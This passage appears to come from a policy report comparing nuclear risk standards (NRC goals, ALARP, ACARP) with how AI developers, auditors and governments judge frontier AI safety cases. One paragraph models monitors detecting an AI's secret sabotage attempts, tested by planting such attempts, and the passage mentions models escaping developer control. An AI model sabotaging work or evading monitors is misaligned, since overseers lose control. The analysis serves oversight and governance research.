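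Developers can also limit what a model can reach, so that they can tolerate its first serious failure. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI resumed most of its testing only after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests. Limits like these can turn a possible disaster into a near miss that researchers can study. But they also change the operational profile, because a model that behaves well on one practice network hasn't faced the choices it would have inside a bank or a power company.

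## How much confidence is enough, and who decides

However good the evidence is, a reviewer can't accept or reject a safety case until somebody has decided how safe is safe enough. Regulators make that decision for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Aviation regulators set the limit at one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and nuclear regulators in the United States and Britain have published their own figures. AI developers mostly choose their own standard and usually express it in words rather than numbers.

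### The American safety goals

After Three Mile Island, the NRC spent several years deciding how much risk a nuclear plant may add for the people living nearby. Its 1986 policy statement set two numerical goals. Accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the neighbours' existing risk of sudden death from other accidents, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. The average American then had about a one in 2,000 chance per year of dying in an accident and a one in 500 chance of dying of cancer, so the goals come to about one in two million and one in 500,000 per year.

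To check a plant against these goals, an analyst has to trace a release of radioactivity to the people it would harm. The NRC therefore also uses two simpler objectives: core damage no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radioactivity no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years. A plant that meets the second objective also meets the goal for sudden deaths, as long as such a release would give a neighbour less than a 5% chance of dying.

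The NRC compares these figures with the average of an analyst's estimates, so doubt about the calculation affects the result if the analyst includes it. Suppose an analyst is 99% confident that a plant's core-damage rate is one in 100,000 per year, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is one in 100. The average is about one in 9,100, which just misses the objective, and over 90% of that average comes from the 1% chance. An analyst who left out the doubt would report a rate ten times better than the objective.

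The NRC adopted the goals mainly to judge its own regulations. An applicant still has to meet those regulations and can't get a licence just by calculating a low enough risk.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law starts from a duty to keep reducing risk. In 1949 the Court of Appeal heard the case of a miner killed when the side of an underground road fell in. It held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 contains a similar duty, and engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

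On its own, ALARP would permit a very dangerous plant if making it safer cost enough. After the public inquiry into Sizewell B, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published limits to go with the duty. It treated a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances. It treated a risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between these levels was tolerable only if it was ALARP.

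A hypothetical precaution costs £5 million and would prevent an accident that kills 100 people. If the accident has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year and the plant will run for 40 years, the precaution saves 0.4 lives on average. At £2 million per life, roughly the figure British officials use, that is worth £0.8 million, so the precaution costs about six times its benefit. HSE told the Sizewell inquiry that costs could reach ten times the benefit where the risk to the public was high, but only twice where it was low. The owner would therefore have to pay for this precaution only if the risk was high.

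Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), also demands lower probabilities for worse accidents. Its targets express radiation doses in millisieverts. The average British resident receives about 2.7 a year from all sources.

| Consequence of an accident | Upper level, per year | Level at which inspectors normally stop asking for more |
|---|---|---|
| Dose of 1 to 10 millisieverts to someone off the site | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
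| 10 to 100 millisieverts | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 to 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Over 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Inspectors want stronger evidence as the possible harm grows, much as aviation regulators require stricter checks on software that could crash an aircraft. The bottom right-hand figure matches the one in the AI sketch by Buhl and colleagues, although their sketch concerns an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

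### As confident as reasonably practicable

ALARP limits how much an owner must do to make a plant safer, but not how much the owner must do to check that it is safe. British safety researchers have proposed a companion rule, ACARP ("as confident as reasonably practicable"), which no regulator has adopted. It would require an owner to run another test or pay for another independent analysis unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the confidence gained.

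The idea is appealing because doubt often makes up most of the risk that an assessor can't rule out. Raising confidence in a very strong claim from 99% to 99.9% cuts the cautious upper bound on risk about tenfold. An engineer might have to rebuild part of the plant to reduce the physical risk as much.

ACARP is hard to apply because there is no agreed monetary value for confidence. HSE can put a value on a life saved, but an extra month of testing saves lives only if it uncovers a problem that somebody then fixes, or stops a release that would have done harm. An AI developer would have to estimate the chance of either before deciding whether the month was worth the delay, and a developer in a hurry could easily persuade itself that the chance was small.

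### When almost any probability looks too high

Both national systems assume that an accident has limited consequences. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price considers disasters without such limits and argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. For AI that could threaten the human species, he looks to commercial aviation, which has roughly 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year. He offers that rate, about one accident per ten million flights, as "a very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk.

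Even this bound is uncomfortable, because one chance in ten million of killing eight billion people is 800 expected deaths. How strict the bound is also depends on what unit replaces a flight. If people have a billion conversations a day with AI, a risk of one in ten million per conversation would mean an average of 100 catastrophes a day. One in ten million per year of all AI use would at least be a plausible standard.

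Proportionality doesn't set a clear limit on spending either. At £2 million per life, the lives of the world's current population are worth £16 quadrillion. By HSE's method, lowering the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million would justify spending £16 billion a year, or £160 billion with the factor of ten for high risks. Lowering it by a further one in a billion would still justify £16 million, although nobody could measure such a small change. Counting future generations would raise all these figures.

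The harm caution does is just as hard to estimate. Suppose a year's delay in developing AI would postpone medical advances that save 100,000 lives. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 80,000. No test could show whether the reduction is one in 10,000, which would justify the delay, or one in a million, which would not.

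Critics of this way of thinking call it "Pascal's mugging", because anyone who describes a large enough disaster can demand precautions against it, however unlikely it is. Price accepts the point in principle and says that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning. But he thinks the objection has little bearing on AI at present, because the probabilities of disaster that leading scientists mention are far from tiny. This is a good reason to take the risk seriously now, but it is less help to a regulator deciding when developers have done enough, because by then the developers may have reduced the estimated probability to a level where the objection applies.

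### Numerical limits for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested that the chance of AI causing human extinction should be no higher than about one in 100 million per year. Greenblatt's limit of about 0.25% over an AI company's lifetime, spread over 25 years, is one in 10,000 per year, which is 10,000 times Russell's figure. Greenblatt was describing what a demanding safety case might look like, not recommending that society accept the risk.

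Physicists faced a somewhat similar question during the Second World War, when they considered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led part of the bomb project, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate an equivalent figure for losing control of a highly advanced system. But Compton's colleagues were calculating whether a particular nuclear reaction could sustain itself, and AI developers have no similar equation for loss of control.

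The main objection to such limits is that nobody could show a model meets them. Neither a clean record nor an assessor's confidence in an argument can realistically support figures this small. A developer might respond to an impossible standard by producing a precise but nearly meaningless figure, as NASA's managers did with the Space Shuttle.

A risk limit can still be useful if regulators translate it into something measurable. The NRC did this when it used core damage and large releases as stand-ins for deaths. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI recommended a similar approach for AI. Developers would first decide how much risk is too much, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on those thresholds.

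Suppose a government wanted to limit the yearly chance of a model causing a disaster through secret sabotage to one in 10,000. If it expected one serious attempt a year, and thought that one unnoticed attempt in 100 would lead to disaster, monitors could miss at most one attempt in 100. Testers could check the miss rate by planting attempts. If the monitors caught about 460 in a row, the miss rate would be below 1% with 99% confidence, provided the planted attempts were as hard to spot as real ones. The number of attempts a year and the share of unnoticed attempts that lead to disaster would still be guesses, but they would be public, so other people could dispute them.

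According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models reach an agreed level. That level could be based on an even less direct quantity, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model, but the proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how to pass the check.

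Developers already measure perplexity precisely, but its connection to harm is much weaker than that of core damage. Engineers know how melted fuel can release radioactivity and roughly how much would escape, while nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes able to escape its developer's control. For now, companies could use perplexity to decide when to stop and check a model, but not to determine whether it is safe.

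### Judging safety inside the company

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for what it does. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be challenging, because unexpected complexity appears at each new level of ability.

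*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how the process should work. The training team has to explain how it trains the model to behave well, isolates it from other systems, and monitors what it does. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissent that the team has to answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

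This improves on earlier AI safety cases, and Feakins and colleagues should welcome it, because it requires an argument while the developer can still change the model. The written dissent gives someone the job of finding defeaters, and the individual vetoes mean a worried leader doesn't have to win a vote. But the guidelines don't set the level of risk at which a leader should use the veto. The veto holders also all work for a company that loses time and money when a run stops.

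OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes delay training. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI also had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's highest threshold for hacking. OpenAI itself made the decision to stop and chose what evidence it would need before continuing.

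A written dissent is also only useful if its author feels free to be blunt. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, have told the company's oversight bodies that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, calls the freedom to raise concerns "an essential safety mechanism". The three are one side in a dispute about their own dismissal. A reactor inspector doesn't risk dismissal by raising concerns about a plant, because the plant's owner can't fire the inspector.

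### Outside auditors

Developers have started to give outside assessors access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The rules for the pilot cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know them. The agreement implements voluntary commitments, and the companies hire the auditors themselves.

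Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that nobody has yet agreed what a rigorous AI audit involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, because auditors mainly need access to people. But he worries that auditors who work alongside staff every day will become their friends and find it hard to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

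Inspectors based at American nuclear plants face the same temptation, but the NRC employs them and moves them to another site after some years. An embedded AI auditor, by contrast, may get another contract by staying on good terms with the developer. Embedded auditors are still worth having because they see internal data and can find problems that outsiders would miss, but their approval shouldn't count for as much as a regulator's.

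### Governments and legislators

The European Commission has had the strongest legal powers over AI models since 2 August 2026, when it began enforcing the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, including withdrawing a model from the market. It can also fine companies that don't comply.

The EU AI Office has no risk limit of its own to apply. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Lena, 2026) explains that developers still set the criteria for acceptable risk and have room to decide how fully to justify them. Lena also points to value judgements that look like technical details. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, which makes OpenAI less likely to overlook a dangerous ability. Lena wants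 the Commission to keep a public list of the points where developers make such choices, so that people can compare and challenge them.

California's law, SB 53, also leaves the choice to developers. It requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Its definition of that risk includes a severity threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, but the law sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too quickly for lawmakers to know which rules would work. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how it complies with the California and EU rules, keeping its own Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

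In Britain, AISI tests models only when companies cooperate. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, the first being that acceptable harms and risk thresholds are undefined. The MPs concluded that the government should make these decisions and answer to Parliament for them. Twelve days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave a parliamentary committee four principles for AI, including independent checks on how developers manage risk. The transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) contains no figure for acceptable risk.

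An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would go further by having government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level needs, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. Feakins and colleagues warn against turning safety-case arguments into rigid rules, since the method came from a system in which regulators set the goal and companies explain how they will meet it. A government could avoid that problem by setting the acceptable level of risk and leaving the argument to the developer.

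### The power to say no

In January 2022 the NRC refused a licence to Oklo, a company that wanted to build a small reactor in Idaho, because its application left too many gaps in its account of possible accidents and of which equipment mattered for safety. The NRC had not found the design unsafe, but under the licensing rules the gaps were enough for a refusal. Oklo was free to apply again.

None of the reviewers of AI models has quite this power:

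| Reviewer | Who sets the acceptable risk | What happens if the safety argument is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor regulator | The regulator | The owner can't build or run the plant |
| Senior leaders at OpenAI | OpenAI | Any one of them can stop the training run |
| Outside auditors | Mostly the developer | They report their doubts, and the developer decides |
| European Commission | Mostly the developer | It can investigate and request changes or withdrawal |
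| California | The developer | The state can penalise breaches of the law, but the developer needs no licence |
| AISI | Nobody | It can advise, and the developer decides |

OpenAI's leaders come closest to playing the role of a nuclear regulator, but they are judging their own company. The Commission can act against a model only if it finds grounds to, whereas a reactor owner has to persuade the regulator first. This difference matters most for accidents with no record, because the evidence about them is so often inconclusive.

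Giving an AI regulator the same power would have drawbacks. The regulator would need staff who understand the newest models, and most such people work for developers. A model could also be replaced before a long review of it ended. A refusal in one country might make little difference if a company elsewhere released a similar model. Without an agreed limit on risk, the regulator would also have to decide how much is acceptable one model at a time, as developers do now.
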